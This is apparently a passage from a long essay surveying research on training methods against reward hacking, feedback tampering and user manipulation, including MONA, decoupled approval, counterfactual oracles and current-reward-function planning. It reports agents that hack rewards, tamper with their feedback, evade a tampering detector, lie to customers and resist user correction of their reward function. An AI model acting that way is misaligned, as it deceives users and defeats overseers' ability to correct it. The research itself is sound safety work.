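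Results averaged over ten trials showed the same contrast when a neural network was trained by PPO, a common policy-gradient method. The researchers also started MONA training from a policy that always blocked the camera. The policy unlearned the hack in about as many steps as MONA took to learn the task from scratch, so MONA's safety did not come only from never exploring the hack. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, checked the PPO figures in the released data without repeating the full training. Ordinary training ended with 91.5% reward hacking and 7.7% intended behaviour, compared with 0% and 99.9% for MONA.

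These results show that the mechanism works when the designer controls everything. The gridworld's overseer was unusually good, since its forecasts came from a policy that already solved the task as intended. A fourth environment, a series of auctions between two agents, was inconclusive. Farquhar and colleagues expected ordinary training to produce collusion and MONA to prevent it, but the ordinarily trained agents tried collusion without settling on it.

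### How approval can let the incentive back in

Farquhar and colleagues found that nationality came back into the loan decisions when they based approval on how a different model finished the task. After the trained model wrote its summary, a frozen model made the decision, and the result of that decision became the approval for the summary. The two models could not develop a code together because the frozen model never learned. But the trained model learned how the frozen model reacted to different wordings, and chose wordings that led it to the profitable answer.

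The problem came from scoring summaries only by whether the decision matched the label. This rewards any wording that produces a match, including wording whose effect no reader would notice. The same problem would arise if the frozen model were replaced by a person whose next choice the system could sway. An overseer who reads the summary and judges whether it seems useful, by contrast, has no reason to prefer a slanted one.

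Farquhar and colleagues arrange six ways of building approval in roughly decreasing order of safety:

| Source of the approval | What the system can still exploit |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how well she could finish the task herself after this action | Very little beyond her mistakes about the action, but she rejects any plan she could not carry out |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the system carries on | Her mistakes about a plan she can follow but not produce |
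| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market or a research team, makes the forecast | A predictor that foresees a hack and reports the high reward without mentioning that the hack is undesirable |
| The overseer finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality, and scores the result | Nudges that lead her to complete a hack without realizing it |
| The system finishes the task in a simulator | Any hack that also works in the simulator |
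| The system finishes the task in reality | Everything that ordinary reinforcement learning can exploit |

They expect approval based on the overseer's prediction of usefulness to be the right choice in many cases, and they use it in their main experiments. Predicting usefulness requires less of the overseer than finishing the task would, since people can often judge a plan they could not have devised. How much the overseer has to foresee for a human user is a separate problem that depends on the model of that user.

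A prediction market can steer a recommender toward a hack even when its forecasts are accurate. If traders bet on how highly Bob will rate the service next week, they will correctly forecast high ratings after a conversion, so the system does not have to find the hack itself. It would be riskier still for a company to replace the overseer with a model of logged results and retrain that model after each deployment, because this would repeat the policy iteration that turned one-step choices into long-term optimization on YouTube's metrics.

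A learned overseer need not observe the outcome of each action, but someone must first supply examples of good and bad behaviour. Heath trained two simple classifiers for Camera Dropbox, one to predict intended behaviour and one to predict hacking, and used the difference between their outputs as approval. The best run with calibrated classifiers showed no hacking, but the agent behaved as intended in only 11.9% of cases. Heath notes that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack. The runs were also short, at most 3,072 steps compared with about a million in the original, and most settings used only one seed. Training a classifier to detect hacking also requires someone who can recognize it, whereas MONA is meant to work when nobody can.

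### Longer windows

M-step myopia is a compromise between MONA and ordinary training. Training counts only the immediate rewards within a window of M steps, plus the overseer's approval at the end of the window.

A longer window usually gives a more capable system and more scope for hacking, but not always. Farquhar and colleagues built a small decision problem in which a one-step agent achieves the best possible return, 91, while a two-step agent gets −91 because a tempting second step leads it down the wrong path. Windows longer than one step also overlap. Rewards beyond the current window influence the system's next action, which affects the rewards inside the window, so distant rewards can still indirectly shape the current choice. The researchers think this is probably more benign than optimizing for distant rewards directly, but say the dynamics are hard to predict.

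In Bob's case, a window of just three steps brings the problem back, and the overseer's approval has to favour leaving him alone by more than 70 to change the result. A researcher can plot the horizon at which hacking begins in a gridworld, but a designer who cannot detect the hack has to guess how many steps it would take and keep the horizon well below that number.

The length of a single step raises the same difficulty. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step too short for the system to do unacceptable harm, with a margin of safety, but they add that nobody knows how short that is for a very capable system.

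### Bob with an outside overseer, and Bob as overseer

Suppose we train Bob's recommender with MONA. As before, the immediate reward is his reaction in his current state. The overseer looks two steps ahead and expects the system to repeat its current action. The table gives the sum of immediate reward and approval for four versions of the overseer.

| Overseer | Natural Bob, do nothing | Natural Bob, show content | Believer, do nothing | Believer, show content |
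|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider who applies natural Bob's standards | 30 | −300 | −80 | −100 |
| Outsider who forecasts Bob's later ratings | 30 | 100 | −80 | 300 |
| Bob, asked before the action affects him | 30 | −300 | −300 | 300 |
| Bob, asked after the action has affected him | 30 | 300 | 30 | 300 |

When an outsider applies natural Bob's standards, the system leaves natural Bob alone and stops showing content to a believer, whereas plain one-step training would keep showing it, so this is an improvement for the believer. The margin is narrow, though. If the outsider looked only one step ahead, showing content to a believer would score 100 − 100 = 0 and stopping would score −100 + 10 = −90, so the system would continue. A designer can remove the conflict between Bob's reactions and the outsider's approval by training on approval alone. Farquhar and colleagues count an earlier content-recommendation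 design by Everitt and colleagues as this kind of MONA.

An outsider who cares about later ratings gets the opposite result. The scores for natural Bob, 30 and 100, are the same as under ordinary training with a horizon of three, and the system converts him at once. The theorem doesn't prevent this, because the overseer understands the plan and likes it. MONA keeps the system from discovering a profitable conversion that nobody at the company foresaw, but offers no protection if the company foresees the conversion and wants it. Heath suggests recommenders as a future test for MONA and thinks the main difficulty is building approval that measures genuine value to the user rather than engagement.

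When Bob is his own overseer, the outcome depends on whether he is asked for approval before or after he sees the content. If he is asked before, natural Bob refuses it. But once a random trial has made him a believer, he approves of more content, and the system keeps him a believer. If he is asked afterwards, he scores the content as a believer whichever state he started in, so one-step training favours converting him. The system's action then influences its own approval, and Theorem 3.1 does not remove the incentive for this. Decoupled approval addresses that incentive by collecting feedback about a different action from the one that affected Bob.

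### Hacks within a step, and Ngo's objections

MONA removes only the reward for setting up later steps, so it does not prevent sycophancy, because a flattering reply can earn a good rating by itself. The coding environment also allows a single-step hack, in which the program contains the expected answer to each test. Farquhar and colleagues reply that bad individual actions are often easier to detect than bad strategies, and that designers should combine MONA with scalable oversight, methods that help overseers judge work they could not judge unaided. This practical argument may fail for persuasion, since people can change their minds considerably within one conversation. Shorter steps make each message easier for an overseer to judge, but an effect that builds up over fifty messages may be too small to notice in any of them. MONA does not reward such a build-up, but it discourages it only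 if the overseer disapproves.

Richard Ngo's essay *Arguments against myopic training* (2020) disputes that one-step optimization makes much difference. One of his arguments is mathematical. Let M(s, a) be the overseer's approval of action a in state s. Define a reward

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ · max over a′ of M(s′, a′).

A far-sighted learner values an action at its reward plus γ times the value of the best next action. If the reward is the approval M(s, a) minus γ times M for the best next action, and the learner values every action at M, the subtracted term cancels the value of the next step, leaving M(s, a). M is therefore a consistent set of values for the far-sighted learner, which will prefer the same actions as a one-step learner trained on approval. So a designer with a good approval signal could train a far-sighted system as safely as a myopic one.

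Defenders accept the conversion but doubt its relevance, because people do not naturally write rewards of that form. They usually reward an outcome, such as a high rating, and let the learner find a route to it. If they mistakenly give some state a high reward, a far-sighted learner will seek it from many steps away. A mistaken approval affects only the current choice, so the overseer would have to approve each of ten bad steps to lead a one-step learner through them.

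Ngo answers that the ten approvals may share one cause. An overseer who judges actions by predicting their results, and who wrongly thinks that some result would be wonderful, will approve every step towards it, so her approval has the same flaw as the faulty reward. *Non-myopia stories* therefore lists Ngo's point under objective functions that are implicitly non-myopic. The problem is less serious if people can judge an action by something other than its predicted results. An overseer who rejects a step because it deceives Bob, whatever good she expects from it, provides a safeguard that a reward for outcomes lacks. That safeguard is missing if she only adds up expected benefits, although MONA still confines the system to routes that she can foresee.

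Ngo also considers letting the overseer watch the whole run before approving each action, which he calls semi-myopia. This helps with actions that are hard to judge in advance, such as an email that may look fine until the reply arrives. But it is also more open to manipulation, because the system can earn approval for early actions by influencing the overseer later in the run.

His remaining objection is that a model trained on one-step rewards may still plan ahead, just as language models trained to predict the next word write coherent paragraphs. Farquhar and colleagues agree that MONA does not guarantee against this. It removes the incentive that reinforcement learning creates for multi-step hacks, but a model that has acquired a persistent character in some other way may still pursue them. One-step training does discourage plans that reduce immediate reward, but only while training continues,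 and it has no such effect on plans that leave immediate reward unchanged.

### Whether evaluators should see the outcome

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, draw the opposite conclusion about hindsight. They argue that evaluators should see what happened before they give feedback, because a chatbot can corrupt their forecasts. In their formal model, the value a person expects after a conversation is an average over her beliefs about the world, and the chatbot has just influenced those beliefs. They propose averaging instead over a world model, a separate simulation of likely outcomes that does not depend on what the chatbot said. The chatbot then gains nothing by making the evaluator too optimistic.

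The main experiment is a simulated shop. A customer wants a product with a certain feature, a chatbot describes three options, and the customer buys one or none. Buying nothing is worth 0 and buying a product without the feature is worth −1. A suitable product is worth the lowest price among the suitable options divided by the price paid. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B on 10,000 comparisons per task. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and simulated the outcomes.

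When the chatbot was trained on immediate feedback, customer satisfaction rose during training while the customer's real benefit fell below zero. In one case, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer wanted, although neither did. When feedback came after the simulated purchase, satisfaction and benefit both rose, and the chatbot said that no option had 8K. Restaurant and course recommendations gave similar results. Most of the evidence comes from simulated customers, but participants in an online study also made better choices and were more satisfied when they used the chatbot trained on hindsight feedback.

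Farquhar and colleagues respond that hindsight addresses sycophancy, a single-step hack, but risks encouraging multi-step hacks. In their loan experiment with the frozen model, for example, approval based on the eventual decision rewarded summaries that steered that decision. They would keep the evaluator's forecast and use scalable oversight to make the forecast harder to corrupt.

The two experiments are compatible because the chatbot in the shop cannot change whether the television has 8K resolution, whereas in the loan task the approval depended on a decision that the summary could influence. Influence on preferences resembles the loan task more than the shop. Liang and colleagues score outcomes by fixed preferences, so their result does not cover a person whose preferences change. Seeing the consequences before giving feedback would correct Bob's false expectations about a television.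 But if the system has made him a believer, he would judge the consequences as a believer, who scores the content at 300 in the table above. An outside evaluator would not have changed in this way, but if she approved whatever left Bob content, the system would again have a reason to make him content by changing what he wants.

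## Feedback on actions the system did not take

One-step training still favours converting Bob if he rates the content after watching it. Under decoupled approval, the user still gives feedback at the same point, but about a different action from the one the system took. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, designed the method to counter tampering, in which a system interferes with the process that produces its feedback. Their opening example is a personal assistant that learns to change its user, either by getting them into the habit of giving high ratings or by making their preferences easier to satisfy. The method works well against the first kind of change, which raises all ratings alike, but only partly against the second, which raises some ratings more than others.

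### True feedback and received feedback

The formal setting is the corrupt-feedback Markov decision process, which Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, introduced because the ordinary model assumes that feedback reaches the learner intact. It keeps the usual states, actions, transitions and rewards, and adds queries k, true feedback δ and a corruption function c. One step runs as follows:

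1. In state s, the system takes an action a, and the training program puts a query k to the overseer.
2. The action moves the environment to the next state s′.
3. The overseer's true feedback on the query is δ(s, k).
4. The learner receives c(s′, k, δ(s, k)) in its place.

Feedback corruption is the difference between the true feedback and what the learner receives. An action can corrupt feedback because this difference depends on s′, the state after the action. With approval feedback, the query is an action k, and δ(s, k) expresses how good it would be to do k in state s, including later consequences. Uesato and colleagues assume that the overseer judges this accurately, so that a one-step learner with the highest true approval also achieves the highest long-run return.

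No learner can cope with every possible corruption, as Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). Their example is a robot that receives high reward for standing in the shower. The shower reward may be corrupt, or it may be genuine while the reward for baking cakes is corrupt, and the rewards alone cannot settle which. Bob's ratings leave the same doubt about which of his two selves gives the true ones. Uesato and colleagues therefore assume a particular form of corruption:

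c(s′, k, d) = d + c(s′)

The corruption adds a number to the true feedback d. This number may vary between states, but within a state it is the same for every query. A button that adds ten points to every score fits this assumption. So does a compliment that improves a user's mood, if she then rates everything one star higher.

### The algorithm, and why the corruption cancels

Ordinary approval training asks about the action that the system has just taken. Under the assumption above, the learner then receives δ(s, a) + c(s′). Since a also determines s′, training favours actions that lead to states with a large c. The decoupled version of the policy gradient works like this:

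1. Start with policy parameters θ.
2. Observe the current state s.
3. Draw an action a from the policy π, and draw a query k from the same policy in a separate draw.
4. Carry out a, which moves the environment to s′.
5. Receive the possibly corrupted approval d̃ of the query k.
6. Change θ by α · d̃ · ∇ log π(k | s), where α is the learning rate, and return to step 2.

If the feedback was good, the update makes the query k more probable, and it does not depend on the action taken, a. If k always equalled a, the procedure would be ordinary policy-gradient training on approval. Uesato and colleagues compare their method, decoupled approval, to having a supervisor score every proposed action before the system may carry it out, so that no action can affect its own score. They call this impractical because it keeps a person waiting at every step. Decoupled approval lets the supervisor answer in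 her own time.

Their Proposition 7 states that, on average, the decoupled update equals the update that uncorrupted approval would have produced. The proof takes four steps. First, insert the assumed form of the corruption into the expected update:

E[(δ(s, k) + c(s′)) · ∇ log π(k | s)]

Second, split this into two terms:

E[δ(s, k) · ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c(s′) · ∇ log π(k | s)]

The first term is exactly the update from true approval. Third, look at the other one. The corruption c(s′) depends on the action taken, while the factor ∇ log π(k | s), known as the score function, depends on the query. The program drew the two independently, so the average of the product is the product of the averages, E[c(s′)] · E[∇ log π(k | s)]. Fourth, the score function has a mean of zero:

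Σₖ π(k | s) ∇ log π(k | s) = Σₖ ∇π(k | s) = ∇ Σₖ π(k | s) = ∇1 = 0

The corruption term therefore vanishes, however large the corruption is. The query probabilities must sum to one, so giving every query the same bonus cannot make any of them more probable.

The corruption cancels only on average, so each single update still contains it as noise. The proposition also does not guarantee that training reaches the best policy. Uesato and colleagues prove steady improvement for a simple family of policies that mix two fixed ones, but say they cannot prove convergence for the neural networks used in practice.

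### Working, tampering and a gap of 1

A small example from the paper's appendix has two actions, which we can call working and tampering. The overseer's true approval is 1 for working and 0 for tampering. Tampering adds 10 to whatever feedback arrives in the same step. The learner can then receive four different values:

| Action taken | Feedback on the query "work" | Feedback on the query "tamper" |
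|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 0 |
| Tamper | 11 | 10 |

Coupled training produces only the entries where action and query agree, which are 1 for working and 10 for tampering, so tampering scores 9 higher. Decoupled training produces all four entries. If the system tampers with probability p, feedback averages 1 + 10p on working and 10p on tampering, so working scores exactly 1 higher for any p.

Uesato and colleagues also adapted a version of Q-learning that usually picks the action with the highest estimated value. Drawing the query separately was not enough here. Suppose the system picks the action with the higher estimate on 95% of steps, and a separate draw chooses the action to query with the same probabilities. While tampering has the higher estimate, the average corruption is 9.5. The estimate for tampering settles near 9.5, and the estimate for working climbs towards 10.5, but slowly,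 because only one query in twenty concerns working. Once working has the higher estimate, the system mostly works, and the average corruption falls to 0.5. Nearly all the queries now concern working, so its estimate drops quickly towards 1.5. The estimate for tampering has hardly moved from 9.5, so tampering soon has the higher estimate again.

Statisticians call this confounding. The current policy affects both the action and the query, so during training, queries about tampering occur mainly while the system is tampering. To correct for this, the program applies an importance weight, dividing the size of each update by the probability of the query. Rare queries then produce proportionally larger updates, so both estimates move at the same average rate and the corruption raises them equally. Uesato and colleagues prove that, with this correction, the difference between two actions' estimates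 converges to the difference in true approval. The policy gradient needs no extra weight because ∇ log π equals ∇π divided by π, which already includes the division.

Each version of Q-learning ran 100 times on the two-action problem, starting from random estimates. With importance weights, the estimates favoured working on more than 80% of steps in 98 runs. This happened in 15 runs without the weights and in none with coupled feedback. The decoupled policy gradient reached the same threshold in 95 runs, and the coupled version in none.

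### The Unlock Door experiment

A harder test used REALab, a platform of simulated 3D worlds in which feedback passes through physical objects. The distance between two blocks in the room encodes the feedback value. An agent that pushes or throws a block changes the feedback the learner receives, either for one step or for the rest of the episode, depending on the block. In the Unlock Door task, small apples are worth 1 each, and a large apple worth 10 lies behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so a good agent collects the small ones first.

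The researchers used a synthetic overseer instead of a human. They first trained an agent whose feedback could not be corrupted, then used that agent's value estimates as the approval signal. This signal neither rewarded nor punished tampering. They counted an episode as tampering if the received feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Mean return |
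|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval Q-learning, without importance weights | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled approval Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard, with incorruptible feedback | 6% | 14.8 |

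The largest drop in tampering came before any decoupling, from switching from standard training to one-step training on approval. This cut tampering from 78% to 26% with Q-learning and 18% with policy gradient, because the agent no longer went out of its way to reach the blocks. It still threw a block when it met one on its way to the apples. Decoupling then removed about half of the remaining tampering with Q-learning and two thirds with policy gradient. The decoupled policy gradient agent ended at 6%, the same rate as the agent that had nothing to gain from tampering and presumably bumped into the blocks by accident.

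The results average only two random seeds. Tampering rates varied between seeds by less than 3%, except under standard training, where they varied by 20% across three seeds. The differences in tampering within each pair of methods are probably real, then. Returns varied by up to 1, so the difference in return between the two policy-gradient versions, 13.4 and 13.7, is too small to mean much.

The tampering detector's failure bears directly on influence. The researchers trained a network on labelled examples of tampering, penalized the agent when the network raised the alarm, and ended the episode if the network was more than 50% confident that the agent was tampering. The detector caught every episode with tampering by a standard agent kept aside for testing. But an agent trained against the detector learned to turn between the two blocks and nudge each a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes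 it tampered without triggering the cutoff. The researchers could at least measure afterwards whether a block had moved, whereas a company that penalized detected manipulation of its users would have no such check on the manipulation its detector missed.

In a second task, Seek-Avoid, the approver had learned to avoid tampering. All the approval-based agents tampered in only 1% to 3% of episodes, with or without decoupling. So decoupling matters most when the overseer does not recognize tampering. Uesato and colleagues also generated 1,000 small random problems with large corruptions. The decoupled policy gradient reached at least 80% of the approver's return in all of them, while the coupled version did so in 35%.

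### Bob's ratings do not shift evenly

The random problems satisfied the assumption that corruption is the same for every query, but Bob's feedback violates it. If we take natural Bob's ratings as the true feedback, then once he is a believer, he rates the content at 100 instead of −100, a corruption of +200, and inaction at −100 instead of 10, a corruption of −110.

Uesato and colleagues do not work out a case like this, and the arithmetic that follows is the present author's own. Suppose the policy shows the content with probability p, and Bob answers the query after the action has affected him. One showing converts him and one quiet step restores him, so he answers as a believer with probability p, whichever query he gets. To keep the first calculation simple, let inaction score 0 in both of his states. His expected rating for the query "show content" is then

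100p − 100(1 − p) = 200p − 100,

which is above 0 only if p is greater than one half. The update favours influence once Bob is influenced more than half the time. Below that point training makes the showings rarer, and above it training makes them more frequent, until the system either never shows the content or always does.

Bob's actual ratings lower the threshold, because as a believer he also objects to inaction:

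| Probability that Bob answers as a believer | Expected rating, do nothing | Expected rating, show content |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5 | −90 |
| 50% | −45 | 0 |
| 95% | −94.5 | 90 |

The two ratings are equal at p = 110/310, or about 35%. A learner that starts by choosing with equal odds is already above this value, so decoupled training would lead it to convert Bob.

Decoupling still helps, because a system that rarely shows the content then learns to show it even less. With coupled feedback, showing it earns 100 and inaction earns 10, so training favours conversion from any starting point. More generally, decoupled training favours influence when pΔ is greater than g, where g is the true approval gap in favour of leaving the person alone and Δ is the amount by which influence raises her rating of the influencing action relative to the alternative. If the influence is mild enough that Δ stays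 below g, decoupled training doesn't favour it at any value of p.

Uesato and colleagues call such actions self-aggrandizing because they raise the feedback specifically for queries about themselves. They consider their own assumption "too strong to hold in many real-world settings" and say that it may not hold in REALab either. They suspect that the updates still go in the right direction with high probability if the policy chooses self-aggrandizing actions rarely enough. Bob's case is consistent with this and gives a threshold for "rarely enough", but nothing in the algorithm keeps p below that threshold. A company that starts with a recommender already trained on engagement may start above it.

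Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, offer an interpretation that explains the threshold. In their framework, a designer marks part of the environment as something the system should not use as a means to an end, and scores each action as if that part had developed under some default policy. They classify decoupled approval as the case where the default is the system's own current policy, sampled a second time. Bob therefore answers the query in whatever state the current policy usually leaves him. If that policy converts him on most days, he is usually a believer when he judges the content. They add that the standard convergence results apply only if the default does not depend on the current policy. Decoupled approval does not meet this condition, and the separate proof by Uesato and colleagues relies on the assumption that Bob violates.

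Decoupled training also does not protect preferences that Bob used to hold. The formal model defines true feedback as δ(s, k), where s is the state before the action and may include Bob's beliefs. If Bob was already a believer when the step began, his approval of more such content counts as true feedback, and decoupled training will lead the system to show him more of it. This matches the paper's stated aim of a system that follows the user's current preferences without an incentive to change them.

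### Evidence from conversations with people

No experiment has measured Δ for human overseers under decoupled training, but persuasion research gives some idea of what corruption looks like in people. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then discussed it with a chatbot instructed to argue for or against it.

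The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with nearly all its safeguards removed. Belief in the conspiracy theory rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the chatbot argued for it and fell by 12.1 when the chatbot argued against it. Afterwards, participants who had heard the case for the conspiracy rated the chatbot's arguments 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 in the other group. They were also more likely to report learning something new (6.15 against 5.14 out of 10) and found the chatbot more collaborative.

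Some of the change looks uniform. Trust in generative AI rose in both groups, by 0.52 and 0.37 points on a seven-point scale, so a conversation seems to increase goodwill a little whatever its content. If that goodwill raised all later ratings equally, decoupling would cancel it. The change in belief is different because its direction depended on what the chatbot argued. A participant who has moved towards a chemtrail theory will probably rate a proposed video about chemtrails higher than before, but their rating of a proposed cookery video will probably change little. The distinction between the two kinds of change is not sharp, because in exploratory analyses belief in conspiracy theories outside the conversation also changed.

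This is indirect evidence. Participants rated only the conversation they had just had, not any alternatives, so the experiment cannot be used to calculate Δ. People may also rate a chatbot more highly because it agreed with a suspicion they already had, not because their standards changed. As with the canvassers, the results show what a chatbot can do when instructed, not what it learns from training on feedback.

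After the conversation, a second chatbot session corrected the false claims, and belief fell by 19.2 points. Feedback collected after such a correction might be less corrupt. But somebody has to know which claims need correcting, and in this experiment the correction overshot, leaving belief 5.8 points below where it had started.

### When the query itself persuades

The model of corrupt feedback also assumes, though only in its notation, that the next state depends on the action and not on the query. This is reasonable for an agent that pushes blocks, since asking an overseer about pushing a block does not push it. But a chatbot's actions are messages, and an overseer usually has to read a message to judge it. If the query is a persuasive argument, it has already influenced her by the time she approves it, which restores the link between an action and its own feedback that decoupling was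 meant to remove.

A designer could show the overseer a neutral description instead of the message, but she would then know less about what she is approving. Uesato and colleagues consider decoupled approval harder to give than ordinary approval, because the overseer has to imagine the results of an action that nobody took. When the message is persuasive, a description closer to the original would inform her judgment better, but it could also change that judgment more.

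Decoupling also doesn't help when the overseer is merely fooled. An appendix to *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) distinguishes feedback gaming, which exploits a flaw in how users give ratings, from tampering, which changes the users in deeper and more lasting ways. If users overrate a flattering reply, it will get the same inflated score whether the system gives that reply or only queries users about it, because the error is in the true feedback δ, which decoupled approval takes as given.

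Researchers have since cited decoupled approval more often as a principle than as a training method. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compare training that judges each step of a solution with training that judges only the final answer in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They call decoupling "a particularly pure version of process-based feedback" because it keeps the feedback from depending directly on outcomes. They argue that giving an assistant feedback on individual actions would not prevent changes in its regular users' preferences, but training would not optimize for those changes. Their experiments use school mathematics, which cannot test that claim. In Farquhar and colleagues' loan task, the hack returned when approval came from a frozen model, a method they describe as conceptually related to decoupled approval.

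### Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

If reading an answer is enough to influence someone, a more drastic form of decoupling is to reward only unread answers. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposed this for oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. An oracle whose reward depends on what happens after people read its answer can gain by choosing an answer that changes what they do. For example, *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) describes how scoring rules that make honesty optimal for ordinary forecasts reward a forecaster for pushing outcomes to extremes when the forecast can affect them.

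Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle answers a question about some measurable quantity F. With a small probability, an erasure event E occurs. Nobody then sees the answer o. An automatic system waits for the outcome and pays the oracle a reward S(F, o) according to its accuracy. In all other cases the oracle receives 0 and shuts down, and only afterwards do people read the answer. The reward is thus

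R = I · S(F, o),

where I is 1 if the erasure occurred and 0 otherwise. A typical choice for S is −(F − o)², whose expected value is highest when o equals the expected value of F. Since only erased answers earn anything, the best answer is E(F | E), the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. An answer that manipulates its readers gains nothing, because every time it has readers the reward is already fixed at 0.

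The oracle is rewarded for an erased answer that no one reads, much as a system trained with decoupled approval gets feedback on a queried action that is not carried out. (Optimizing the current reward function, which trains a policy inside a learned model of the world and the reward, applies the same idea to planning.) Unlike decoupled approval, the oracle's protection requires that the oracle cannot manipulate the scoring system and that the erased answer does not affect the world, rather than that corruption is equal across queries.

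The drawback is that the system's answers predict what would happen if nobody saw them. Armstrong and O'Rourke show this with a small neural network that forecasts the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the public sees a forecast, the company's profit becomes 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would have earned 6 without publicity and its published forecast is 6, it earns 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. During training, the network's error on erased forecasts fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not. A published forecast of 10.5 would have been correct, since 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5, but the counterfactual oracle is not trained to give it.

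The design also limits which questions people can ask, because an automatic system must be able to score the answer without anyone acting on it. Asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if somebody tests the treatment even when the answer is erased. After an erasure, people must not ask a second oracle the same question, or the first oracle's answer will describe a world shaped by the second's. The scoring requirement is severe for a recommender, because it has to be scored on how Bob reacts to a video, and he cannot react to a recommendation he never sees. The method therefore suits forecasts about Bob better than choices of what to show him.

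A later design, in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), confines the erasures to the model that the system uses for planning, so no real answers are wasted. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, objects to the counterfactual question itself. Anyone who reads the answer knows that the premise "nobody reads this" is false, so whenever the outcome depends on what she comes to believe, the answer describes a situation she is not in. In Heitzig's view, influence is the purpose of asking, and the danger is that the oracle may be able to choose among several answers that would each come true once announced.

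Heitzig illustrates this with a founder who asks how likely her company is to succeed. Announcing 0.1 discourages investors enough to make 0.1 correct, and announcing 0.9 encourages them enough to make 0.9 correct. He proposes a rule that requires the oracle to report a set of values, specifically the smallest set that consists of exactly the outcomes people would bring about by adopting any part of it as their forecast. He proves that such a set always exists and that it shrinks to a single number when the answer has no effect on the outcome. For the company that would earn 6 with no forecast, a version of the rule restricted to intervals gives a range from 6 to 10.5, assuming that investors respond to the top of a range as they would to a single forecast. The upper end is the profit that a self-fulfilling forecast would produce. Because the rule determines the answer, the oracle would still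 influence the investors but could not choose in which direction.

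## Judging outcomes by the user's initial preferences

Decoupled approval follows whatever Bob wants at the start of each step, so once something has made him a believer, the system serves the believer. A designer who wants to protect his earlier preferences can record them when the interaction begins and score everything that follows by that record. Carroll and colleagues call this the initial-reward objective:

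maximize the expected value of Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ₀), for t = 0, …, H − 1.

This formula uses θ₀, the person's state at the start, whereas real-time reward uses θₜ, their state at each step. Its appeal is that the system gains nothing by changing a person, because the changed person's ratings don't count. If Bob starts out natural, doing nothing adds 10 per step and showing him the content subtracts 100 each time, so the best policy leaves him alone however long the horizon. The sum excludes the ratings of 100 he would give as a believer, which made converting him worthwhile under real-time reward.

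This objective also gives no reward for inflating a person's ratings. Real-time reward favoured influencing the person who wanted inaction in both of her states, because influence raised all her ratings. By her initial ratings, leaving her alone for two steps earns 5 + 5, while influencing her and then stopping earns 0 + 5. More generally, suppose a policy is best under every set of preferences a person might come to hold. Real-time reward sometimes ranks another policy above it, but this objective never does, because the policy is also best under the person's initial preferences.

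### Planning with the current reward function

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a close relative of this objective. They want to stop an agent from rewriting the program that computes its reward, or from interfering when its user corrects that program. Their remedy, current-reward-function optimization, goes back to a 2007 proposal by Schmidhuber for programs that can change their own code. The agent needs a learned model that predicts how the world responds to its actions. At step k it plans as follows:

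1. Take the reward function Θₖ that is in force now.
2. Simulate the future states that each candidate policy would lead to.
3. Add up the rewards that Θₖ gives to those simulated states.
4. Carry out the first action of the best policy, then start again with whatever reward function is in force at the next step.

An ordinary agent maximizes the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ) over future steps t, so it can gain by changing Θₜ. At each step k, this agent instead maximizes the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ), and it can't affect Θₖ because that was set before it acts. It adopts each new reward function as it arrives, unlike an agent with the initial-reward objective, which would keep Θ₀ for the whole run.

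The agent may therefore undo its own work, for example by pushing rocks into a goal area and later removing them to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues distinguish two variants of the agent by how they handle this time inconsistency. One accounts for the possibility that a different reward function may guide its later actions, while the other plans as if its current reward function will guide them all.

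They compare the variants in a gridworld where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Two parameters, each +1 or −1, determine the reward for a rock and for a diamond. The agent can flip a parameter by standing on its tile. At first the parameters wrongly reward rocks, but if the agent visits the user's tile, they change to the intended values, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. Everitt and colleagues work out the best behaviour for each agent, without training any:

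| Agent | Best behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | Sets both parameters to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Current reward function, anticipating its own change | Avoids the user and the tiles, and collects rocks |
| Current reward function, ignoring its own change | Neither avoids the user nor touches the tiles, receives the correction, and collects diamonds |

The anticipating agent protects its reward function because its action affects the next reward function, which affects its next action, and so the later states that its current reward function scores. Ignoring the change breaks this chain, because the agent's plan no longer connects the next reward function with the next action. Everitt and colleagues suggest that some versions of SARSA, which values an action by what the agent will actually do next, may anticipate the change, while Q-learning, which assumes the best next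 action, may ignore it.

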